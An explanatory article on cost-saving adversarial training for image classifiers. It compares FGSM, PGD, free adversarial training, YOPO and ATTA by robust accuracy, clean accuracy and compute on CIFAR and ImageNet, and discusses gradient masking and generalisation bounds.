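# Cheap adversarial training for deep networks: free and universal variants, and how they fare against strong attacks

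## What is adversarial training, and why does it cost so much?

Adversarial training makes neural networks harder to fool. The people training a network repeatedly alter its training examples so that the current version gets them wrong, then adjust the network to get them right. Researchers have studied the method mostly on image classifiers, and Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, still count it among the most effective defences. It is slow because finding a damaging alteration takes several extra runs through the network for every batch of images, and the search starts over each time the network changes.

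An image classifier uses a picture's pixel values to compute a score for each of a fixed set of classes, and predicts the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers, usually millions of them. A loss function measures how bad a prediction is. The loss is close to zero when the network gives the correct class a high probability, and it grows as that probability shrinks. Each training step runs a batch of images forward through the network's layers, computes the loss, and works backward through the layers (backpropagation) to get the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change with each weight. The step then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Running forward and back once is called a forward-backward pass. These passes take up most of the computing time in training, so the number of passes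 is a convenient measure of how much computation training takes.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) points out that backpropagation yields a gradient for the input as well as for the weights. Anyone who has a copy of the network can therefore compute whether making each pixel slightly brighter would raise or lower the loss, which is most of what they need to attack it.

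### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could change a deep network's classification of a test image almost at will by adding a perturbation too small to see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. The same images often fooled other networks, including ones with different layers or training data, which made it hard to attribute the errors to a peculiarity of one training run.

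Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used simple arithmetic to explain why small changes to an image can fool a network. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have average magnitude m. Shifting every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by εmn. The change to the sum therefore grows with the number of values, although each value changes by only ε. Even a 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values. Random noise of the same size does far less damage because its effects on the sum mostly cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this is enough to make them vulnerable. In their best-known example, a network that had correctly recognised a panda labelled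 it a gibbon after each pixel value changed by about the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what the attacker may do and what the attacker knows. The usual threat model limits the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any one pixel value, to a perturbation budget, ε. With ε = 8/255, the attacker may change every red, green and blue value in the image by up to 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker lacks this access. Evaluations of adversarial training usually assume a white-box attacker, which is harder to defend against.

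Researchers don't expect real attackers to stay within an ℓ∞ budget. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) say in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that robustness within such a budget is not the end goal of secure machine learning. Researchers study it because it is easy to state and test.

An attacker computes a per-image perturbation separately for each picture. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools the network on most pictures it is added to. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that such patterns exist for the leading image networks of the time.

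### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form it has kept since. They wrote the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the perturbation, L for the loss and 𝔼 for the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the permitted perturbation that makes the loss on an image as high as possible while the weights stay fixed. The trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that make the average of these worst-case losses as low as possible.

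The formula is attractive because a small enough worst-case loss on an image guarantees that no permitted perturbation fools the network on that image, whatever method the attacker uses. But computing the true maximum is NP-hard, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) note in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. Practical methods therefore substitute an attack that finds a high loss but not necessarily the highest, and most disputes about cheap adversarial training concern this substitution. Training then lowers the loss on the perturbations the attack found, which no longer guarantees robustness. Whether the true worst case also improves depends on how good the attack is.

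The outer problem is easier. After finding a perturbation, the trainer holds it fixed and updates the weights on the altered image as usual. Mądry and colleagues justified this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient at an exact inner maximum gives a useful direction for updating the weights. The theorem's assumptions do not strictly hold for these networks, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily in the experiments.

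### Two attacks: FGSM and PGD

The cheapest stand-in for the inner maximum is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues derived from their linear explanation:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The attack takes one forward-backward pass of the image through the network, which gives the gradient for every pixel value. The attacker then adds the full ε where the gradient is positive and subtracts it where the gradient is negative, regardless of the gradient's size.

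Projected gradient descent (PGD) spreads the search over several smaller steps. PGD-K, the version with K steps, goes like this:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Run the altered image forward and back to get a fresh gradient for every pixel value.
3. Move each value by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Clip any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the edge of the budget.
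5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been K steps.

If a pixel has value 100 and the budget is 8/255, the attacker can set it anywhere from 92 to 108. If the gradient at the original image is positive, FGSM moves the pixel to 108. PGD-7 with steps of size 2 might start at 105. The first step moves the pixel to 107, and the second would move it to 109, so clipping returns it to 108. The other pixels have also moved, so the gradient for this pixel may now be negative. If it stays negative, the remaining five steps (106, 104, 102, 100, 98) leave the pixel at 98, below its original value. FGSM does not reach 98 because it computes the gradient only once, at the original image, and moves the pixel by the full budget in that direction.

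Mądry and colleagues trained on small colour photographs using PGD with seven steps of size 2 at ε = 8. To test how well PGD searches, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many perturbations that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. They took this as evidence that an attacker who relies on gradients will not do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that no number of restarts can rule out a rare perturbation with a much higher loss.

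Training on examples made by PGD with several steps is multi-step adversarial training. It remains the standard against which researchers measure cheaper methods.

### What the experiments measure

Four collections of labelled images appear again and again in this research:

- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, according to Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
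- CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images too, but TIB's *CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100* (2024) lists 100 classes, so there are far fewer examples of each.
- Tiny-ImageNet has about 100,000 training images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes, by the count in Galilai Group's *Tiny ImageNet*.
- ImageNet, from which Tiny-ImageNet comes, has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes.

Training methods trade off clean accuracy, robust accuracy, and compute. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a specified attack with a specified budget. Compute is the amount of computation used in training, measured in forward-backward passes or in hours on stated hardware.

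Results from Mądry and colleagues show how the two accuracies pull against each other. They trained the same wide network on CIFAR-10 in three ways and attacked each version at ε = 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD-7 | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
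| On PGD-7 examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Multi-step training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points and raised robust accuracy under PGD-20 from almost nothing to 45.8%, so the network still misclassifies more than half of the attacked images. A robust accuracy means nothing unless the attack is named, since the same network in the bottom row scores 45.8% under PGD-20 and 56.1% under another attack. Every such figure is an upper bound that a stronger attack could lower, which is why later work relies on AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

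The bound can be very loose. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) added a penalty to adversarial training that pulls the network's outputs for a clean image and its altered version towards each other. It reported a robust accuracy of 27.9% on ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255, against a suite of attacks with at most ten steps. Four months later, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps with the same budget on models released by Kannan and colleagues, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. Kannan and colleagues replied that their figures came from other, unreleased models, so the comparison is not exact. But Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual images and found it bumpier than in an ordinary network. Adversarial examples still existed, but gradient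 steps took longer to reach them.

### Why training on FGSM looked useless

At first, adversarial training seemed to need only one gradient step per adversarial example, which would have added little computation. Before FGSM, each adversarial example required its own optimisation, which was too slow to repeat throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM, a one-step attack, partly to get round this. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples after ordinary training and 17.9% after training on such examples.

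The test used the same attack as the training, and that turned out to matter a great deal. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an ImageNet network on examples from a variant of FGSM that takes its single step towards the class the network considers least likely. When each pixel could change by up to 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, accuracy under the training attack was 73.9%, against 29.5% for ordinary training. When the attack took many smaller steps instead, accuracy was only 1.5%, against 0.7% for ordinary training. They also tried training on multi-step examples, but this took a lot of computation and did not make the network more robust, so in 2016 it was not obvious that training with more steps would help.

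In the middle row of the table above, the FGSM-trained network scores 95.1% under FGSM but 0.0% under PGD-7, where a network with no defence does slightly better. It also scores higher on FGSM-attacked images than on clean ones, which is suspicious. Kurakin and colleagues had seen the same effect and called it label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, and they believed a single signed step is so regular that a network can learn to recognise the pattern and infer the label from it.

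Tramèr and colleagues found a deeper problem with using a one-step attack in place of the inner maximum. The training loss may become small because the network has become robust, or because its loss surface has become so sharply curved near each training image that a single gradient no longer points towards an adversarial example. In the second case, the attack fails but the adversarial examples remain. This is called gradient masking, and we can't distinguish it from robustness by looking at the training loss alone.

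Tramèr and colleagues then looked for signs of masking in the ImageNet network of Kurakin and colleagues. One-step and multi-step perturbations had an average cosine similarity of 0.13 in an undefended network of the same design (1 would mean the same direction), but only 0.02 in the adversarially trained network. Smaller gradients could not explain this, because the trained network's gradients were larger on average. The training had weakened the one-step attack itself, whatever network it was used against. The undefended network got 36.4% of the one-step examples built on the trained network wrong, compared with 43.8% of those built on another undefended network.

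Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that FGSM would solve the inner problem exactly if the gradient were constant within the budget. This is roughly true for small budgets, where Mądry and colleagues considered FGSM a reasonable training attack, but they found it inadequate at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Researchers therefore turned to attacks with more steps, which require more computation. When Wong, Rice and Kolter revisited FGSM training in *Fast Is Better Than Free* (2020), they described it as long dismissed as ineffective.

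### Counting the cost

Ordinary training needs one forward-backward pass per weight update. Training on PGD-K examples needs K passes to build the perturbation and one more to update the weights. PGD-7 training therefore needs eight passes per update, and FGSM training, which uses a single step, needs two.

Measured training times follow the count fairly closely. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) report that a wide network took 780 minutes (13 hours) to train normally on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes (nearly four days) to train on PGD-7 examples, about seven times as long.

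The obvious way to shorten training is to take fewer attack steps. In their CIFAR-100 results, training on PGD-2 took 2,053 minutes, about 60% less than the 5,157 minutes for PGD-7, but robust accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 22.8% to 17.1%. Clean accuracy rose from 59.9% to 67.9%, so someone who cared mainly about unaltered images might prefer the PGD-2 network.

The added training time is now less of a problem on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. Pan and Yao trained a smaller network on CIFAR-10 in 6,954 seconds, just under two hours, with multi-step training and in 1,996 seconds with FGSM training. A factor of three and a half is a nuisance on a two-hour job, though it adds up for anyone who has to repeat the job with dozens of settings. On ImageNet, a similar factor applies to a job that already takes a long time.

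Kannan and colleagues were the first to apply multi-step adversarial training to ImageNet. Training took about six days on 53 machines, each with one P100 graphics card. Without the logit penalty, their model reached a robust accuracy of only 3.9% against the strongest attack they tested. Engstrom and colleagues broke the released models that were trained with the penalty.

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, used more hardware and had more success. They took 30 PGD steps before every weight update and spread each batch of 4,096 images over 128 V100 cards. Training took about 38 hours for a 101-layer network and about 52 hours for a 152-layer one, the latter equivalent to about nine months on a single card. The plain 152-layer network kept 52.5% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 16. The attack was targeted, meaning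 that it had to produce a particular wrong class chosen at random, which is easier to withstand than an attack that succeeds with any mistake. The additional steps can't be credited with the whole improvement over Kannan and colleagues, because the two teams also used different networks and Xie and colleagues trained on adversarial images only. Shafahi and colleagues judged clusters of this size to be far beyond the reach of most organisations.

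Extra hardware helps only up to a point, because a cluster can split up the images in a batch but not the steps of PGD. Each step needs the gradient at the place where the previous one ended. The trainer also cannot compute a set of adversarial examples once and reuse it, because the weights change with every update and a perturbation that fooled the old network may not fool the new one. Each image poses its own inner maximization problem, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion stress must be solved separately. Xie and colleagues used 31 passes per batch, 30 to alter the images and one to update the weights.

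## How does free adversarial training avoid the extra gradient computations?

For each weight update, PGD-7 training uses seven passes to compute gradients for the pixels and an eighth to compute gradients for the weights. Free adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, computes both in the same pass, so it needs only as many passes as ordinary training. The tradeoff is that the network must train on each batch several times in a row, and the attack is computed against a network that changes after every step.

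### One backward pass, two gradients

Let f₀ be the network's first layer and θ₀ its weights. By the time backpropagation gets there, it has computed p, the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output. The chain rule then gives two gradients:

$$\nabla_{\theta_0} L = p\cdot\nabla_{\theta_0} f_0(x+\delta,\theta_0), \qquad \nabla_{\delta} L = p\cdot\nabla_{\delta} f_0(x+\delta,\theta_0)$$

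The trainer uses the first product to change the first layer's weights, and an attacker uses the second to change the pixels. Both contain the same p, which takes nearly all the computation because it requires the whole forward pass and the backward pass through every later layer. Ordinary training leaves out the second product, which it doesn't need. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes the pixel gradient as the usual backward pass extended by one layer. It uses this gradient to detect when single-step training is about to fail, and treats it as requiring no extra computation.

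PGD training doesn't share anything in this way. Mei, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Fast AdvProp*, note that an attack pass takes somewhat less computation than a training pass because it skips the weight gradients. That is probably one reason why Shafahi and colleagues found that PGD-7 training took only about seven times as long as ordinary training, rather than the eight times expected from the number of passes.

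But a shared pass provides the gradient for only one attack step. The next step needs a gradient at the newly altered image, which takes another pass. Shafahi and colleagues kept these extra passes but also used each one to update the weights.

### The algorithm, line by line

The trainer chooses a replay count m, sets the perturbation δ to zero once, at the very start of training, and then does the following:

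1. Draw a batch of images and add the current δ to it.
2. Run the altered batch forward and back once, keeping the weight gradient and the pixel gradient.
3. Update the weights with the weight gradient, as in ordinary training.
4. Move every pixel's perturbation by the full budget ε in the direction of the pixel gradient's sign, and clip the result to stay between -ε and ε.
5. Add the new δ to the same clean images and repeat steps 2 to 4, until the network has trained on this batch m times.
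6. Draw the next batch, but keep δ as it is.

An epoch is one pass through all the training images. Free training runs for 1/m as many epochs as ordinary training, so the total number of weight updates stays the same.

Step 4 updates the perturbation with a pixel gradient computed before step 3 changed the weights. Each attack step is therefore slightly out of date, because it targets the previous version of the network but is applied to the updated one.

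Step 6 is what Shafahi and colleagues call a warm start. The perturbation has one slot for each image in the batch, so the first image of the new batch starts with the pattern built for the first image of the old one, even if one shows a frog and the other a truck. The attack corrects this from the second replay on, so only m - 1 of the m passes use a perturbation fitted to the image, and with m = 1 none would. Several of the same researchers had earlier updated weights and perturbation together in universal adversarial training, where this mismatch doesn't arise because all images share one pattern.

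The full-size steps also restrict where the attack can go. Take a pixel with value 100 and a budget of 8/255, starting from zero perturbation:

| Sign of the gradient | Value before clipping | Value after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| + | 108 | 108 |
| + | 116 | 108 |
| − | 100 | 100 |
| − | 92 | 92 |
| + | 100 | 100 |

The pixel can only ever be 92, 100 or 108, because a perturbation of -ε, 0 or ε is still one of those three values after a step of size ε and clipping. If the gradient is exactly zero, the pixel doesn't change. PGD-7 with a random start and steps of size 2 can end at many values in between. The restriction does less harm than it might, because a nearly linear loss is highest at the edges of the budget. But the search can't make small corrections, and it needs two steps to move a pixel from one edge to the other.

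### What the same number of updates costs

Suppose a training run on CIFAR-10 makes 80,000 weight updates with batches of 128 images. One epoch is then 391 batches. The three methods compare like this:

| Training | Weight updates | Forward-backward passes | Batches drawn | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 | about 205 |
| PGD-7 | 80,000 | 640,000 | 80,000 | about 205 |
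| Free, m = 8 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 10,000 | about 26 |

Free training makes N updates in N passes but draws only N/m batches, because it uses each batch m times. Each image takes part in about 205 updates under all three methods. Free training groups these into about 26 runs of eight, whereas the other two methods spread them over 205 separate occasions. Raising m lengthens the attack without adding passes, but it also reduces the number of batches drawn, so the data vary less from one update to the next.

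### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Shafahi and colleagues trained wide networks with several replay counts and compared them with networks trained with PGD-7. On CIFAR-10, both training and attacks used ε = 8/255.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 under PGD-20 | Minutes | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 under PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 | 78.8% | 0.0% | 811 |
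| Free, m = 2 | 91.5% | 33.9% | 816 | 69.2% | 15.4% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.8% | 41.2% | 800 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 767 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 | 62.1% | 25.9% | 780 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.9% | 46.3% | 785 | 59.3% | 25.2% | 776 |
| PGD-7 | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 | 59.9% | 22.8% | 5,157 |

On CIFAR-10, free training with m = 8 took one seventh as long as PGD-7 training and performed about equally well, with robust accuracy one point higher and clean accuracy 1.3 points lower. On CIFAR-100, its robust accuracy was three points higher and its clean accuracy two points higher.

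Longer attacks hardly changed robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network with m = 8 had an accuracy of 46.2% under PGD-100, 46.3% under PGD-20 with ten random restarts, and 46.6% under a 100-step attack on the Carlini-Wagner loss, which measures how far the correct class's score exceeds the highest wrong one. Across five training runs with m = 8, robust accuracy had a spread of about 0.2 points.

All of these attacks follow gradients, so on their own they can't rule out gradient masking. Shafahi and colleagues plotted the loss around two test images and found it about as smooth as in a PGD-7 network, with the steepest change in the adversarial direction. Because two images are a small sample, Cheng, Fu and Farnia (2024) provide better evidence in *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training*. They tested networks with the square attack, which changes images by random search and needs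 no gradients, and with adversarial examples made on other robust networks. Their free-trained networks withstood both better than their PGD-trained ones, which would be unexpected if free training merely hid the gradients.

### Results on ImageNet

Free training made ImageNet feasible on one machine. Each run with a 50-layer network took less than 50 hours on four P100 cards, against the 128 V100 cards of Xie and colleagues. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Shafahi and colleagues used much smaller budgets and defended against attacks that succeed with any mistake. At ε = 2/255 they found:

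| Training | Clean | Under PGD-10 | Under PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Free, m = 2 | 71.2% | 37.0% | 36.3% |
| Free, m = 4 | 64.4% | 43.5% | 43.4% |
| Free, m = 6 | 60.6% | 42.0% | 41.9% |
| Free, m = 8 | 58.1% | 40.0% | 40.0% |

Robust accuracy peaks at m = 4 on ImageNet and at m = 8 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Replaying each minibatch more than four times lowers the ImageNet network's accuracy on both attacked and unaltered images.

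The comparison with multi-step training is also less favourable than on CIFAR. At ε = 4/255, free training with m = 4 reached 60.2% clean accuracy and 31.8% under PGD-100. Training on PGD-2 examples, which take only two attack steps, reached 64.1% and 36.3%, about four points higher on both measures. Free training took 3,016 minutes, less than a third of the 10,435 minutes for PGD-2 training.

Shafahi and colleagues point out that a larger network closes the gap. Free training of a 152-layer network gave 64.4% clean accuracy and 36.0% under PGD-100, nearly the same as PGD-2 training of the 50-layer network. However, it took about 7,200 minutes, roughly 2.4 times as long as free training of the smaller network, which eliminated most of the time saved. The larger network also needs more computation each time someone uses it. Someone with the hardware for the PGD-2 run would probably prefer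 the smaller network.

### What "free" leaves out

The method is free only in that its passes take no more compute than those of ordinary training with the same number of updates. Ordinary training still took 13 hours on CIFAR-10, and single-step training soon competed with the free method on total time.

Replaying batches can lower accuracy even without an attack. Shafahi and colleagues measured this effect by training networks on unaltered images with each batch repeated m times. They worried that a network might forget a class if the informative images of it all came early in an epoch. Small values of m did little harm, but large ones drastically lowered clean accuracy. Even at m = 16, though, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed above the 87.3% of the PGD-7 networks, whereas free training had already fallen to 83.9% at m = 10. Replay therefore can't account for the whole decline, and much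 of it must come from training on altered images, as in any adversarial training.

A higher m gives the attack more steps on each batch but also reduces the number of epochs, though a trainer might prefer to set the two separately. PGD training can lengthen the attack without reducing the number of epochs, but this requires more passes through the network.

PGD takes all m steps against the same network, whereas free training updates the weights after each step, so its perturbation comes from one step against each of m slightly different networks. Cheng and colleagues call this a weaker adversary. It still works because a single update changes the network very little, so a perturbation that raised the loss before the update usually still raises it afterwards. This isn't guaranteed, and at larger budgets free training can itself suddenly lose its robustness.

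Sharing the pass can interact badly with momentum, which most trainers use to add a running average of recent gradients to every weight update. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) warn in *You Only Propagate Once* that if this average builds up over several versions of the same batch, overfitting becomes a serious problem.

Mei and colleagues had a different problem when they adapted the shared pass to a method that uses adversarial examples to improve accuracy on ordinary images. Their networks used batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values by the average and spread over the current batch. Because the same batch was used for both the attack and the training step that followed, information leaked between its images. The leak raised training accuracy on adversarial images to 88.0%, against 73.3% on clean ones, although the adversarial images should have been harder. They fixed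 this by shuffling the adversarial images across graphics cards, so that each was normalised with different images.

None of this has put people off the method. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) used free training for all of its adversarially trained models.

### Does free training generalise better?

Networks trained on PGD examples are often far more accurate on attacked training images than on attacked test images. This difference in robust accuracy is the generalisation gap, and a large gap is usually called robust overfitting. Free training uses a weaker attack yet matches PGD-7 on test images, so it may overfit less. Cheng and colleagues tried to prove something like this.

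The proof uses algorithmic stability. It compares two training runs on sets of n images that differ in a single image. If the two networks have nearly the same worst-case loss on every possible image, the training method is stable, and by a standard theorem the expected generalisation gap (measured in loss) can't exceed the difference in their worst-case losses. So the task is to bound how far the weights of the two runs drift apart.

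The two runs are identical until one of them draws the image that differs, and then their weights separate slightly. If the trainer finds the exact worst perturbation at every step, two networks with almost equal weights can have perturbations at opposite ends of the budget, up to 2ε apart. Training on these different images pushes the weights further apart at every update, by an amount that does not shrink as n grows. In free training, the perturbation moves by gradient steps from a common starting point. When the weights and perturbations of the two runs are nearly equal, their gradients are too, so the size of the existing differences limits how fast the runs separate.

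For T weight updates, this leads to the following bounds on the gap:

$$\text{exact attack: } O\!\left(\Big(\frac{T}{n}\Big)^{\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+1}}\right), \qquad \text{free training: } O\!\left(\frac{T^{\frac{\lambda'}{\lambda'+1}}}{n}\right)$$

If T grows in proportion to n, the first bound stays where it is and the second shrinks towards zero. The constant λ is βc, where β measures how fast the loss's gradients can change and c sets the learning rate. For free training,

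$$\lambda' = \beta c\left(1 + \frac{\beta c}{m} + \alpha\varepsilon\psi\beta\right)^{m-1}$$

where α is the attack's step size and 1/ψ is the smallest size the pixel gradient ever takes.

The proof assumes that the loss is smooth, the learning rate shrinks steadily, the budget limits the perturbation's Euclidean length (its ℓ2 norm) rather than its largest pixel change, and the attack starts from a random point for each new batch instead of carrying the perturbation over. These simplifications are fairly common. A bigger problem is that the result compares only upper bounds on the two gaps, and a smaller upper bound doesn't show that the gap itself is smaller.

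The explanation also seems to overstate the role of simultaneous updating. Cheng and colleagues prove a third bound, for single-step training, which completes its attack before updating the weights, and this bound has the same form as the one for free training. The better bound comes from taking a limited number of gradient steps instead of doing an exact search, and PGD-7 training does that too. Real multi-step training may therefore be more stable than the idealised version in the theorem.

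Their experiments allow a direct check. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and a 50-layer network on Tiny-ImageNet at ε = 4/255, with equal numbers of weight updates, and measured robust accuracy under PGD on training and test images:

| Training | CIFAR-10 training | CIFAR-10 test | Gap | Tiny-ImageNet training | Tiny-ImageNet test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 95.1% | 43.7% | 51.4 | 100.0% | 13.9% | 86.1 |
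| Single-step | 81.4% | 38.9% | 42.5 | 100.0% | 13.5% | 86.5 |
| Free, m = 2 | 37.9% | 28.2% | 9.7 | 99.2% | 12.3% | 86.9 |
| Free, m = 4 | 63.7% | 46.3% | 17.4 | 99.8% | 14.5% | 85.3 |
| Free, m = 8 | 55.6% | 48.2% | 7.4 | 60.2% | 15.7% | 44.5 |
| Free, m = 10 | 52.7% | 46.9% | 5.8 | 39.5% | 16.8% | 22.7 |

The gap on CIFAR-10 falls from 51.4 points to 7.4 with m = 8, as the theory would suggest, but only 4.5 points of that drop come from higher test accuracy. The other 39.5 come from lower accuracy on the training images. A network can narrow its gap by fitting the training data less well, without improving its test accuracy. With m = 2, the gap is under ten points, but test accuracy is the worst on CIFAR-10. With an ℓ2 budget, the case that the theorem covers, free training with m = 8 cut the gap from 34.5 points under PGD-7 training to 8.9, but test accuracy was practically the same (65.4%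 and 65.5%).

Two other results fit the theory badly. Single-step training has a bound comparable to that of free training, yet its gap on CIFAR-10 is several times larger. On Tiny-ImageNet, free training updates weights and perturbation together at m = 2 and m = 4, as it does at m = 10, but it overfits as badly as PGD-10. The gap closes only at high replay counts. The theory doesn't clearly predict this, because m divides the number of batches drawn, which lowers the full bound, but also appears in the exponent of λ′, which raises it.

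When Cheng and colleagues trained on 10,000 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the gap did shrink faster with more data under free training than under PGD training, as predicted.

Early stopping can give much of the same benefit. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) had already used stability to study robust overfitting, and showed that early stopping makes training more stable in theory. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Cheng and colleagues, PGD-10 training had a test accuracy of 47.1% and a gap of 6.6 points after 50 of its 200 epochs, but its accuracy had fallen to 43.7% by the end. Free training with m = 4 had reached only 35.4% at the corresponding stage. So the robustness advantage of free training in the table is mostly due to PGD-10 training running for too long. Free training still takes less computation, since its complete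 run takes 200 passes for every batch in the training set, while 50 epochs of PGD-10 training take 550.

*Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training* instead attributes robust overfitting to the sign function in PGD, which turns small differences between gradients into large differences between perturbations. The sign function may well be part of the cause, but free training under an ℓ∞ budget also uses it, with larger steps, and still had much smaller gaps on CIFAR-10.

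### YOPO: repeat only the first layer

Zhang and colleagues published another way to save passes at almost the same time, called YOPO ("you only propagate once"). They started from the earlier equation for the pixel gradient, ∇L = p · ∇f₀. The perturbation enters the network only through the first layer, so if p stayed fixed, an attacker could take any number of steps by recomputing the first layer alone.

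In fact p does change when the image changes, because the later layers respond differently to a different input. YOPO treats it as constant for a few steps and then recomputes it. The version YOPO-m-n works as follows:

1. Run the altered batch through the whole network, forward and back, to get p.
2. Take n attack steps with this p, recomputing only the first layer each time.
3. Compute the weight gradient and add it to a running total.
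4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 m times, then update the weights once with the total.

YOPO-5-3 thus takes 15 attack steps in about five full passes, where PGD-10 training takes ten steps in eleven passes. Zhang and colleagues derived the method from optimal control theory, treating the network as a system that evolves layer by layer and the attacker as a player who can perturb only its initial state. They note that free training is essentially YOPO-m-1, except that YOPO keeps the weights fixed until it has finished with the batch. The attack therefore runs against a fixed network, and YOPO avoids the problem with momentum.

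They tested on CIFAR-10 with a wide 34-layer network at ε = 8/255. YOPO-5-3 reached 86.7% clean accuracy and 48.0% under PGD-20 in 476 minutes. Free training with m = 8 reached 86.3% and 47.0% in 667 minutes, and PGD-10 training reached 87.3% and 47.0% in 2,713 minutes. YOPO-3-5, a more aggressive version, took only 299 minutes but fell to 43.0% under PGD-20, evidently because five steps on a stale p were too many or three refreshes too few. Shafahi and colleagues answered that free training with m = 10 matched YOPO-5-3's 48.0% when using the same network and batch size.

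The speed-up over PGD-10 comes partly from the first-layer trick and partly from shorter training, since Zhang and colleagues trained YOPO for 40 epochs and PGD for 105. At 40 epochs, PGD-10 training would have taken a little over 1,000 minutes, about twice as long as YOPO-5-3 rather than nearly six times. They argue that YOPO needs fewer epochs because it learns from all the intermediate perturbations, which is plausible, but they did not report PGD's results on the shorter schedule.

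### ATTA: keep each image's perturbation for the next epoch

When free training draws a new batch, it no longer matches each perturbation to the image it was computed for. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method called ATTA that keeps this match. ATTA stores the altered version of every training image and starts the next epoch's attack from it. One new step per epoch can be enough because the steps add up across epochs.

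Reusing perturbations across epochs depends on their still working after an epoch of weight updates. Zheng and colleagues tested this by attacking a network with adversarial examples generated on its own weights from one, two and three epochs earlier. The old examples kept more than 93% of their effect, whether measured by errors or by loss, and transferred better than examples from separately trained networks. On CIFAR-10, single attack steps accumulated over ten epochs raised the loss as much as a fresh PGD-12 attack. They suggest that the same property may explain why free training works, since its perturbations only have to stay effective through one update at a time.

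Reusing perturbations from one epoch to the next creates two problems that reuse within a batch doesn't. Training usually flips and shifts images at random to add variety, so a stored perturbation no longer lines up with the image. ATTA records each transformation and reverses it before storing the perturbation. Without this correction, robust accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 51.0% to 42.6%. The weights also change quickly early in training, which makes the first perturbations useless later, so on CIFAR-10 ATTA restarts from small random perturbations every ten epochs.

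Zheng and colleagues compared all the methods on the same graphics card, again with a wide 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a budget of about 8/255. ATTA-k takes k attack steps per epoch.

| Training | Clean | Under PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 87.5% | 47.1% | 2,027 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.5% | 47.7% | 640 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 86.4% | 48.2% | 335 |
| ATTA-1 | 85.7% | 51.0% | 134 |
| ATTA-10 | 83.8% | 54.3% | 690 |

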